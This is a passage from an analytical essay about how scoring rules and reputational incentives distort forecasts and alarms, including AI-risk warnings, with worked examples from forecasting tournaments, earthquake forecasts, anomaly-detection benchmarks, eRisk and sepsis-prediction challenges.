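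The drawback is that nobody's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$ in a contest with $n$ people, so even a perfect forecaster in a contest of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the most accurate person is almost certain to win. But honest reporting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if news about one event doesn't change people's beliefs about the others, which is doubtful for AI. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) considers a weaker standard for such cases, under which every sensible report stays within a set distance of the forecaster's belief.

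Contests can also give people a financial reason to withhold evidence, which makes their early warnings less useful. Sempere and Lawsen describe an AI forecasting tournament with a $50,000 prize whose organisers had to require three comments from each participant after a quiet first round. One of Metaculus' top ten forecasters told them about commenting less over time after realising that "it's better for me not to share".

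### Looking back only after a disaster

Changing the prize rules doesn't remove reputational rewards. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters can choose which of their results to publicise. The public also tends to look back at forecasts only when something has gone wrong.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's reduced sentence of two years.

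If people check forecasts only after disasters, the event weight is infinite and the best report is always 100%. If they instead check every forecast made before a disaster but only one in twenty of the others, the event weight is 20, and a forecaster who believes the probability of disaster is 10% does best by reporting 69%.

Lerch and colleagues show in a simulation how this habit can make a bad forecaster look good. They compare a perfect forecaster, who makes the best possible use of the available information, with an "extremist" who always adds 2.5 to the same forecast. The outcomes average zero, and only 5% are above 1.64.

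| Average squared error (lower is better) | Perfect forecaster | Extremist |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.67 | 6.96 |
| Highest 5% of outcomes | 2.12 | 1.61 |

A forecaster who makes extreme predictions beats a perfect forecaster on extreme outcomes only when outcomes are hard to predict. With good enough information, the perfect forecaster does better on those outcomes too. New AI dangers are probably hard to predict, since there are few past cases to learn from.

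Scoring disasters and quiet periods separately doesn't help, because sorting forecasts by outcome itself creates bias, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows. Lerch and colleagues explain that sorting by forecast is safe. A reader can look up every time someone gave a danger at least a 50% chance and count how often it happened. Lerch and colleagues also recommend proper scores that give more weight to the severe end of the scale whatever the outcome. On one such score, where lower is better, the perfect forecaster gets 0.018 and the extremist gets 0.575.

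### People who called the last crisis

Someone who correctly predicted a rare event may be a worse forecaster than those who missed it. Among 100 experts, for example, ten might predict a crash every year, while the other 90 predict one only when they have strong evidence. If nine of those 90 have such evidence before a given crash, 19 experts will have predicted it, including the ten who predict one every year.

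Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found support for this idea in a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) quotes a newspaper account of the survey data, which covered about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. An outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the one who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes "had, by far, the worst forecasting record".

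Sung Won Sohn predicted a high inflation figure when most economists expected a low one. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that "forecaster of the year" awards could go to "a procession of cranks".

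These results come from a few years of ordinary economic data. Average accuracy may also be the wrong test of someone whose job is to warn of catastrophes. Economists who stay near the consensus will almost never predict an extreme event, and FT Alphaville notes that the consensus misses even ordinary recessions. It also defends the economist Nouriel Roubini's 2006 speech about a coming housing collapse, because the speech explained how the damage could spread through the financial system. That explanation would have been useful even if Roubini had been wrong about the recession's severity. One correct warning about AI is weak evidence that its author will be right again, but the reasoning behind it may deserve attention.

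### The race to publish

Credit for being first also affects how long people check their evidence. Suppose an evaluator has tested an AI model and is 60% sure that it has a dangerous capability. The evaluator gains 1 point of reputation for publishing first and being right, and loses 1 for publishing a false claim. Another month of tests would reveal the truth, but if the danger is real, there is a chance $q$ that a rival will publish first and the evaluator will gain nothing.

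For an evaluator who is 60% sure the danger is real, publishing now is worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average. Waiting is worth $0.6(1-q)$, where $q$ is the chance that a rival publishes first, because the evaluator then publishes only if the danger is real and no rival already has. Publishing now is therefore the better choice once $q$ exceeds two thirds. An evaluator who is 80% sure should publish now once $q$ exceeds 25%, while one who is only 50% sure should always wait.

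An evaluator who is 60% sure that a danger is real could avoid overconfidence by publishing that figure. They would be prematurely overconfident if they announced the danger as an established finding because "60% sure" would earn less credit.

Structural biology provides good evidence on such races. Researchers compete to work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a database that includes standard measures of quality. Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that researchers also report when they take a sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. These dates show who was working on the same protein at the same time.

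*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that the most promising proteins attracted more competition, and that researchers finished their structures faster and with lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first, which suggests that racing was at least part of the cause. Hill and Stein put the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

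*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) measures the penalty for finishing second in a scientific race. Second-place projects were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). Scientists expected to lose 59% of their citations, iSchools reports, which is almost three times the actual loss.

Overestimating the loss from publishing second could make an evaluator much more willing to rush. Suppose a rival is certain to publish first if the danger is real and the evaluator waits. An evaluator who expects to lose 59% of the credit by coming second should rush when they are more than 63% sure the danger is real. If they knew the loss was only 21%, they should wait unless they were more than 83% sure. Journals and funders could therefore reduce haste by giving more credit to confirmations, or by telling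 people how much credit confirmations already get.

The comparison with biology is limited because a rushed protein structure is usually a rough version of the right answer, while a rushed report of an AI danger may be false. News organisations are in a race more like the evaluator's, but an error may harm them less if they can correct it within the hour. If a false report loses a quarter of a point instead of a whole one, rushing at 60% confidence has a higher expected score than waiting once $q$ exceeds one sixth.

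### Why the first alarm is weak evidence

Even if nobody rushes or exaggerates, the first alarm from a large group is less reliable than an alarm from one member chosen in advance. Suppose a dangerous event has a 2% chance of happening each month. A monitor has a 50% chance of detecting it when it happens and a 2% chance of raising a false alarm when it doesn't. The chance that an alarm from this monitor is right is

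$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.02} = 34\%.$$

Now suppose there are 20 such monitors, which make their errors independently. They will almost certainly detect a real event between them, but there is also a 33% chance that at least one raises a false alarm in a quiet month. When the first alarm arrives, the chance that it is right is only

$$\frac{0.02 \times 1}{0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.33} \approx 6\%.$$

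The alarm has raised the probability only from 2% to 6%. Further alarms in the same month are much stronger evidence.

| Monitors that have raised an alarm | Chance that the event is real |
|---|---|
| At least 1 of 20 | 6% |
| At least 2 of 20 | 25% |
| At least 3 of 20 | 74% |
| At least 4 of 20 | 97% |

The rise is this steep only because the monitors are independent. If they all use the same test or repeat the same rumour, four alarms may provide little more evidence than one. A reader therefore needs to know how many people were looking for the danger, and how many of those who raised an alarm had their own evidence.

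Monitors in a large group can also be stricter about raising alarms. Suppose each monitor detects 15% of events and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet months. The 20 monitors together would still catch 96% of events, and the first alarm would be right about half the time. But a prize for being first discourages this strictness, because a strict monitor will usually lose to a hasty one.

### When warners are too slow

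Some reputational pressures delay warnings instead. If a false alarm would damage an evaluator's reputation nine times as much as being first and right would improve it, staying silent is better for their reputation until they are at least 90% sure, even if a rival is certain to publish first. This calculation leaves out the harm that a late warning does to other people.

Herding, or staying close to others' forecasts, has a similar effect. Sempere and Lawsen show that under some scoring rules, a person who knows nothing about a question scores better by copying the crowd's average than by skipping the question. People who copy the crowd for this reason also tend not to update often. Suppose 60 out of 100 forecasters have copied a crowd forecast of 10%, and the other 40 read alarming test results and move to 50%. The average rises only to 26%, and the median stays at 10%. Metaculus uses a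 median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, which reduces the delay in the crowd forecast.

How strongly people herd may depend on where they work. Mitchell and Pearce examined interest rate and exchange rate forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's panel of economists, and their results are consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than forecasters employed by financial institutions. One possible reason is that independents gain more from attention, while bank employees have more to lose from a conspicuous mistake. If the same is true in AI, independent commentators may warn too early and company employees too late, even when they see the same evidence.

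## Measuring calibration when some events resolve early

If independent commentators do warn too early and company employees too late, their track records should eventually show it. Events that the commentators call 70% likely will happen less than 70% of the time, and events that the employees call 70% likely will happen more often than that. But a question about an unscheduled event can resolve Yes early, while a No has to wait for the deadline, so a track record based on the questions resolved so far will include too many events that happened.

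### The surprisingly-early bias

Suppose a forecaster has answered 200 questions like the one about Google, each covering 24 months, and has correctly given a 20% chance every time. For 100 of the questions the deadline has passed, and 20 of those events happened. The other 100 questions are halfway through, and about 11 of those events have already happened. Someone who counts every resolved question finds that 31 of the 111 events, or 28%, happened and wrongly concludes that the forecasts were too low.

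A forecaster who believed 20% but reported 28% would look perfectly calibrated in the same count. The error can therefore hide the exaggeration that timeliness rewards encourage. It can also cause a model trained on resolved questions to make forecasts that are too high.

Lehmann calls this the surprisingly-early bias and demonstrates it with a simulation of 100,000 independent events. In the simulation, a perfect forecaster knows the exact probability that each event will happen by its deadline. Lehmann checked this forecaster's calibration at ten points in time. Events happened more often than forecast at the first nine, and as often as forecast at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

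Lehmann then looked at 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus events that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that month. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 events raised the observed frequency for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. The bias would be larger on a site where most questions run for years, as many AI questions do. If OpenAI reports a self-improvement risk level in 2027, that Yes will enter the record 14 years before a No could.

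The remedy is to keep only questions whose deadline has passed, including those that resolved early. Metaculus already adjusts its public track record for the bias. Dropping every question that resolved early would remove all 20 events from the example's 100 finished questions and leave 80 that resolved No, so honest forecasts of 20% would look far too high. For questions that can resolve early only as No, such as whether a prime minister will stay in office until 2030, the bias is in the opposite direction, and the same filter removes it.

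Tests of AI forecasters on past events have a related flaw. If a test in 2025 includes only resolved questions, a model can deduce that "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" resolved Yes, because nobody could confirm a No before 2036. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another had answers that could be deduced this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test.

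### When averaging favours early events

Even after removing questions with future deadlines, an auditor can bring the event weight back by averaging forecasts in the wrong way. To separate calibration from other skills, statisticians often split the average Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination}.$$

Uncertainty is the score someone would get by always stating the overall frequency of the events. The auditor measures miscalibration by grouping similar forecasts and squaring the gap between each group's forecast and how often its events happened. Discrimination measures how much the groups' event frequencies differ from the overall frequency, so a higher value is better.

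Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, extended this method to averages in which some forecasts count more than others. They applied it to four forecasting systems that had answered the same 76 questions in the IARPA tournament. (They add up the errors on all of a question's answers, so their scores are higher than the ones here.)

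| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.353 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.349 |
| Miscalibration (lower is better) | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.607 | 0.597 | 0.573 | 0.553 |

Systems 1 and 4 had almost the same Brier score, although System 1 was the worst calibrated and System 4 the best. System 1 made up for its poor calibration by being the best at telling outcomes apart, which System 4 was worst at. A total score therefore can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates.

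The tournament averaged the daily scores within each question and then averaged across questions, so one day's forecast counted ten times as much on a 10-day question as on a 100-day one. This is harmless if the length of the question is fixed in advance, but not if the event itself ends the question. Imagine 100 questions scheduled to last 100 days, each with a 20% chance that the event happens on day 10 and no chance after that. An honest forecaster gives 20% for ten days and then 0%. The 20% forecasts make up the whole of the 20 questions that end early, but only a tenth of the other 80. With the tournament's weights, the events given a 20% chance seem to happen

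$$\frac{20}{20 + 80 \times 0.1} = 71\%$$

of the time. An audit that used these weights would find fault with the honest forecaster and approve of one who reported 71%. Dividing by the scheduled length brings the figure back to 20%.

Merkle and Hartman also had to combine questions with unrelated answers, such as election winners and price ranges, so they repeatedly shuffled which answer counted as the first and averaged the results. This works for comparing systems in general, but it would make a tendency to overstate Yes harder to detect, because Yes and No would keep switching positions. They mention an alternative that would suit an audit of timeliness rewards better, which is to label answers by whether the status quo holds.

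### Scoring a forecast of timing before the event

Waiting for every deadline can take decades. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the Survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at under 10%. As Lehmann explains, nobody can fairly check the whole set of forecasts until 2038, because the earthquakes that haven't happened yet still might. If the Survey had given a probability for each year, we could now check the years that have passed.

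An auditor who does this knows the dates only of events that have already happened. The others will happen after the audit, if at all, and statisticians call their dates right-censored. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, by Taggart, Loveday and Louis of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, explains which scores still reward honest forecasts when the audit date is fixed in advance.

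Scoring only the events that have already happened can favor forecasters who predict events too early. Taggart and colleagues tested this kind of scoring on 10,000 simulated products that fail after about six months on average. One forecaster makes the best use of detailed information about each product. A second has the same information but always predicts failure too early. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. On those products alone, the second forecaster gets a continuous ranked probability score of 0.237, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.315 (lower is better).

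The survival-CRPS also includes products that haven't failed, but it too gives the pessimist a better score. It counts a forecast for dates after the audit only if the product has failed by the audit. The event weight for those dates is infinite, so a forecaster scores best by reporting that failure is certain.

The solution is to ignore every part of the forecast that concerns dates after the audit, whatever has happened by then. The continuous ranked probability score then adds up the squared gaps only as far as the audit date, $\tau$:

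$$\int_0^{\tau} \left[F(s) - \mathbf{1}\{s \ge T\}\right]^2 ds.$$

Here $F(s)$ is the forecast probability that the event happens by date $s$, and the second term switches from 0 to 1 on the event's date, $T$. The honest forecaster now gets a lower, and therefore better, score than the pessimist, with 0.232 against 0.275 at six months and 0.479 against 0.558 at twelve. The log score also remains proper if it uses the forecast for the event's date when the event has happened, and the forecast probability of no event by $\tau$ when it hasn't.

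Suppose the forecaster in the opening case believes there is a 5% chance of a crossing by the end of June 2027 and an 11% chance by the end of December. They could report those figures or exaggerate them to 20% and 35%. At the end of 2027, an auditor checks whether a crossing had happened by each date and adds the two Brier scores.

| What has happened by the end of 2027 | Score for 5% and 11% | Score for 20% and 35% |
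|---|---|---|
| Crossing by the end of June | 1.69 | 1.06 |
| Crossing between July and December | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| No crossing yet | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Expected score | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The exaggerated report scores better whenever a crossing occurs, so an audit of past events alone would favour it. The honest report has the better expected score because the forecaster thinks there is an 89% chance of no crossing in 2027. The result doesn't depend on the forecasts for 2028, so it can't show whether they were good.

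Taggart and colleagues prove that an auditor who checks early can also fairly score a median date, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, but not an average date. Someone who moves the last 10% of their probability from 2030 to 2130 adds ten years to the average without changing the forecast for any date before 2030. Forecasters of AI milestones should therefore give medians or ranges.

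The method works even when most events never happen within the period. The Bureau compared two systems for predicting when Australian rivers would flood within the next seven days. In over 81% of cases the river never reached the minor flood level, but one system still scored better, with an average error of 3.3 hours compared with 3.7. Forecasting sites may have a further problem if they withdraw questions or close at unpredictable times, because the cut-off date is then random. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) extends proper scores to these cases.

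### A test for premature swings

Another test needs no outcomes because it uses only the changes in a forecast over time. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be learning something. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty at a forecast of $p$ as $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

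The proof takes one line of algebra. When a forecast changes from $p$ to $p'$, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

$$(p'-p)^2 - [\,p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\,] = (2p-1)(p-p').$$

Rational forecasters can't expect their next forecast to be higher or lower than the current one, or they would already have changed it. The average of $p - p'$ is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression.

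Suppose the forecast probability that Google will cross its threshold rises from 50% to 90% after a startling test result, then returns to 50%. Each change adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so the total movement is 0.32. Uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, so the reduction is zero and all of the movement is excess.

One such swing proves little, because a forecast of 90% should sometimes turn out to be wrong. If the next piece of evidence will move the forecast to either 100% or 50%, a rational forecaster at 90% should expect the fall 20% of the time. The fall produces an excess of 0.32 and the rise produces −0.08, so the expected excess is $0.2 \times 0.32 - 0.8 \times 0.08 = 0$. If half of a forecaster's 90% forecasts fell back to 50%, the average excess would be 0.12, a sign of premature overconfidence.

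Only extreme swings in a forecast would fail the test on a single question. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for a question that starts at 50%, a rational forecaster's total movement will exceed 2.69 at most 5% of the time. To reach that, a forecast would have to go from 50% to 90% and back eight times, then move to the final outcome. They therefore recommend averaging over many questions, with a total movement of at least 3.

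They applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move too much in the second half, so the excess wasn't just chance. Random reporting errors could explain it only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%. But the organisers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so prize money for early correct forecasts can't have caused the excess movement.

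The cause may be a more general habit of misjudging how strong evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave people evidence of known reliability. People reacted too strongly to evidence that was right less than about 64% of the time, and too weakly to more reliable evidence. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. Sports betting and stock options markets showed a similar pattern, moving too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. Most early evidence about an AI threshold in 2028 is weak, so forecasts may swing too much even without a timeliness reward.

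The test is poor at detecting forecasts that are too high. Suppose someone believes an event has a 20% chance of happening, but reports 35% and keeps that number until the outcome is known. Their expected movement is 0.183 and the expected reduction in uncertainty is 0.228, so they seem to move too little. When a change starts at 50%, its movement always equals the reduction in uncertainty, however unreasonable the change is. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a bias towards one outcome.

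A simple check for such a bias is whether forecasts fall on average. In the opening case, about 11 of 100 honest forecasts of 20% will have risen to 100% after a year because of a crossing, and the other 89 will have fallen to 11%, so the average is still 20%. Under the faulty divisor described earlier, the best-scoring forecasts start at 50% and fall to 14% if there is no crossing, so their average falls to about 23%. An auditor who includes open questions can detect this drop a year before any of them can resolve No.

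An informal analysis applied the movement test to Metaculus' crowd forecasts on 5,335 questions in March 2023 and found no clear evidence against rational updating. But it tested each question separately before averaging the results, which makes a shared pattern hard to detect. Dividing average movement by average reduction in uncertainty, as Augenblick and Rabin recommend, gives excess movement of about 25% overall and 52% for the 199 AI questions, though without a pooled significance test either figure could be due to chance. The analysis also covered only the second half of each question's life, when the incentive to exaggerate is weakest, and mixed yes-or-no questions with numerical ones, which need a different formula for uncertainty. Because it used the crowd's forecast, opposite swings by individuals could also have cancelled out.

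### What a fair audit needs

Exaggeration and overreaction should be greatest early on, so an audit should report calibration separately for forecasts made, say, two years, one year and one month before the deadline, rather than before the day the question resolved. In the 24-month questions, an honest forecast is about 1% in the month before a question resolves No, but can be as high as 20% in the month before an event. Among honest forecasts made a month before resolution, almost all those above 1% would therefore come true.

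The audit should also analyze scheduled and unscheduled events separately. In an even mixture from Hoga and Lehmann's data, events given a 79% probability would happen about 74.5% of the time, compared with 70% for unscheduled events alone. An auditor would therefore need almost four times as many cases to detect the error in the mixture.

As a check, the auditor should repeat the calculation with one forecast per person and event, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as the first forecast or the one standing on a fixed date. Otherwise a few people who update constantly can dominate the results. Counting every day that a forecast stands also makes honest forecasts look too high, because a forecast that nobody updates stands for longer if the event never happens.

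Finally, the audit needs enough resolved events. Suppose a forecaster states a probability $s$ for events that really happen with frequency $a$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of accusing a calibrated forecaster, the auditor needs roughly

$$n = \left[\frac{1.96\sqrt{s(1-s)} + 0.84\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{s-a}\right]^2$$

independent events.

| Stated probability | Actual frequency | Resolved events needed |
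|---|---|---|
| 79% | 70% | about 175 |
| 36% | 30% | about 490 |
| 10% | 5% | about 240 |
| 4% | 2% | about 630 |

Of 50 events given a 79% probability, about 40 should happen if the forecaster is calibrated and about 35 if the forecaster exaggerates, a difference that chance could easily produce. Comparing scheduled with unscheduled events directly takes about 370 of each, because both frequencies are uncertain.

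These are numbers of events, not forecasts. The average unscheduled event in Hoga and Lehmann's data attracted 258 forecasts, so 175 forecasts could all share one outcome. Only events with forecasts near the stated probability count. If one question in ten receives a forecast near 79%, the auditor needs about 1,750 resolved questions to find 175 such events. Nobody is likely to have 630 independent, resolved warnings of AI catastrophe, so an auditor has to judge people who issue such warnings mainly by their forecasts of more common events.

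## Automated monitors scored on how soon they raise an alarm

Scoring can make an automated monitor raise alarms too soon, even without human motives such as impatience or concern for reputation. Engineers compare monitors by their benchmark scores, set the alarm threshold where the score is highest, and sometimes train the monitor on the score itself. If the score gives more credit for early alarms or only a small penalty for false ones, each of these steps favours monitors that raise alarms on weaker evidence.

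Three well-known scores reward early alarms in different ways. Researchers built them for machine sensors, social media posts and hospital records, which offer far more past events to test on than AI risks do.

### A bonus for early detection

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark tests software that watches streams of numbers, such as server loads or machine temperatures. Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, describe its first version, which has 58 data files. They centre a window on each labelled anomaly, and the windows together cover 10% of a file. Only the first alarm in a window counts. Its value depends on its position $y$, which runs from −1 at the start of the window to 0 at the end:

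$$\sigma(y) = \frac{2}{1+e^{5y}} - 1.$$

An alarm at the start of the window scores 0.99, one at the labelled anomaly scores 0.85, and one at the end scores 0. *Latent Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Change Point Detection* (2022) lists the standard weights, under which a detector loses 1 point for a missed anomaly and at most 0.11 for a false alarm.

In Lavin and Ahmad's example, a detector raises two alarms inside a window and three outside it. The first alarm inside the window adds almost 1 point and the second adds nothing. The false alarms subtract 0.11, 0.09 and 0.11, so the total is 0.69, although three of the five alarms were false.

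Most of the pressure towards hasty alarms comes from the small penalty for false alarms, with the bonus for earliness having a much weaker effect. If a detector will miss an anomaly unless it raises an alarm now, a hit at the labelled time scores 1.85 points more than a miss, while a false alarm loses 0.11 points. The alarm therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a $0.11/(0.11+1.85) = 6\%$ chance of being right. If the detector could instead wait until the labelled time and be certain whether there is an anomaly, waiting would lose only 0.14 points, and an alarm at the start of the window would raise the expected score only if it had at least a 44% chance of being right.

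The benchmark rescales the results so that a perfect detector scores 100 and a silent one scores 0.

| Detector | Standard weights | False alarms cost double | Misses cost double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numenta's own | 64.7 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| Etsy's Skyline | 35.7 | 27.1 | 44.5 |
| Random | 16.8 | 5.8 | 25.9 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random detector assigns each data point a random number. Lavin and Ahmad chose the standard weights so that random alarms on 10% of the points would score zero on average. But they tuned every detector's threshold on the same data they used for scoring, and a random detector does better with fewer alarms. A single random alarm has a 10% chance of landing in a window, where it scores about 1.7 points more than a miss, and a 90% chance of losing at most 0.11 points, so it gains about 0.07 points on average. Skyline's score of 35.7 should therefore be compared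 with the random detector's 16.8 rather than with zero.

*Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) reports a seemingly opposite criticism by Singh and Olinsky, who found that the score rewards avoiding false alarms too much and penalizes detectors too little for missing many anomalies. The weights may explain the disagreement. *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* gives the default penalty for a false alarm as 1 point instead of 0.11, which would raise the 6% threshold to 35%.

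Singh and Olinsky also complained that the score isn't clearly defined for every situation, and later papers use it differently. *Latent Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Change Point Detection* starts the window at the anomaly and counts every earlier alarm as false. A warning before the event can therefore raise the "Numenta score" in one paper and lower it in another.

### A deadline for finding people at risk

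In the eRisk challenges, software reads people's Reddit posts and tries to identify who has depression or another condition. *t-SS3* (2019) explains that the organisers split each person's posting history into ten chunks. After each chunk, the software either flags the person or waits for more.

The organisers score the decisions with the early risk detection error, or ERDE, where lower is better. Ignoring someone who isn't at risk costs nothing. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives the other costs in the pilot task: 1 for missing a person at risk and about 0.13 for a false alarm. Correctly flagging someone after $k$ texts costs

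$$1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k-o}},$$

where $o$ is a deadline set by the organisers. With a deadline of 50 texts, a correct flag costs almost nothing after 40 texts, 0.5 after 50 and almost 1 after 60. The software gains practically nothing by flagging someone after 10 texts instead of 40, but a flag ten texts late is as bad as a miss. (Both papers liken a late flag to a false alarm, but with these costs it is nearly eight times worse.)

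The pilot's test set had 401 people, of whom 52 had depression. Three imaginary detectors show what the score favours:

| Detector | Average ERDE (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Flags everyone before the deadline | 0.113 |
| Flags nobody | 0.130 |
| Finds all 52 people with no false alarms, but ten texts late | 0.130 |

The first result follows from the organisers' decision to set the penalty for a false alarm equal to the share of people with depression, $52/401$. If that share is $s$, the penalty per person is $s(1-s)$ for flagging everyone and $s$ for flagging nobody, so flagging everyone always gets the lower penalty.

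*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) criticises using one deadline for everybody and suggests basing each person's deadline on their behaviour. Releasing texts in chunks makes the problem with a single deadline worse. If a person's 1,000 texts are split into ten equal chunks, the first contains 100 texts, so no decision about that person can meet a deadline of 50. The paper also points out that in its task even the people labelled negative were already at some risk. The software had to recognise when someone crossed a critical level, which is closer to the problem of AI danger thresholds than finding a previously absent risk.

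### Hourly alarms for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2019 the medical data project PhysioNet ran a challenge in which algorithms had to predict every hour whether an intensive-care patient would develop it. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the scoring. An alarm scores highest six hours before onset and gets some credit at any time from 12 hours before to three hours after. The penalty for not raising an alarm grows from six hours before onset.

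An alarm in a given hour earns at most 1 point, and an hour without one loses at most 2. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) gives the penalty as 0.05 for both a false alarm and an alarm more than 12 hours early. The scores change linearly over time between these values.

If a patient's sepsis begins in hour 48, an algorithm that raises the alarm every hour from hour 36 to hour 51 earns 7.5 points, while one that raises no alarm loses 10. The difference of 17.5 points equals the penalty for 350 hours of false alarms.

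The penalty for a false alarm is small, but an algorithm that raised alarms constantly would still score worse than one that never raised any. About 7% of the patients in the public data had sepsis, or one for every 13 or so who didn't. The records average about 40 hours, so constant alarms would lose about 2 points for each patient without sepsis. That adds up to about 25 points lost for every patient with sepsis, more than the 17.5 gained.

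Setting the threshold was harder when the algorithms moved to a new hospital. The organisers released training data from two hospital systems and kept data from a third hidden. Reyna and colleagues rescaled the scores so that a perfect algorithm gets 1 and one that never raises an alarm gets 0. *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020) reports that the five best official entries scored between 0.40 and 0.43 on the first two systems but between −0.04 and −0.16 on the third, which is worse than never raising an alarm.

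The entries kept some ability to tell patients apart. Reyna and colleagues also measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. Entries that did well on AUC in the first two systems also did well in the third, with rank correlations of about 0.94, but the same correlations for the challenge score were close to zero. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that thresholds tuned in one place were wrong in another.

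The most detailed evidence that the score itself encouraged premature alarms comes from *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, by Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, whose team finished sixth. They trained their model with weights taken from the score. At the threshold that gave the best score, the model first raised the alarm a median of 27 hours before sepsis, although the score penalises any alarm more than 12 hours early. It also raised an alarm at some point for 45% of the patients who never developed sepsis. Because sepsis was rare, at most about 15% of the patients it flagged can have had it.

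Hammoud and colleagues attribute the premature alarms to the weights. An error in the hour of onset counts 33 times as much as one made 12 hours before, so a small gain in certainty at onset can outweigh many premature alarms during training. This is plausible, but they report no model trained without the weights for comparison. Something else may have contributed, because the model assigned 283 of 407 patients a higher risk 15 hours before onset than at onset.

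Frequent alarms can still be the right choice. Reyna and colleagues cite a study of septic shock in which each hour of delay was associated with a 3.6% to 9.9% increase in mortality. An alarm raised at a 5% chance isn't overconfident if the staff understand it as a reason to check the patient. But Reyna and colleagues warn that false alarms use up hospital resources and erode trust.

### Random detectors that look skilled

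Other common measures can also make a poor alarm look good. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined an alert in use at two county emergency departments. The alert missed too many cases to be useful, and random alerts did about as well on two measures: the share of patients without sepsis who got no alert, and the share of patients with no alert who didn't have sepsis. Both figures can be high simply because most patients don't have sepsis.

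Another weakness of the AUC is that random guesses can score above the expected 0.5 when a monitor gets many chances to raise an alarm. In *auc cheating*, jscalvert shows that if sepsis always begins in hour $n$ and other patients always leave after $m$ hours, random hourly scores give an AUC of $n/(n+m)$. With onset after 60 hours and other stays of 40 hours, the AUC is 0.6, because the patients with sepsis had more hours in which a random number could cross the threshold. A monitor of long-running AI agents could benefit in the same way if the runs that end badly are longer than the others. jscalvert proposes comparing a monitor with random scores produced at the same times.

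*The Hiremath Early Detection (HED) Score* (2026) proposes subtracting a monitor's average reading before the event from its readings afterwards. A monitor that always shows 60% would then get no credit for immediate detection. But credit rises linearly with the later reading, so if two monitors have the same average before the event, one that jumps to 100% gets more credit than one that rises to 70%, even if the evidence supports only 70%.

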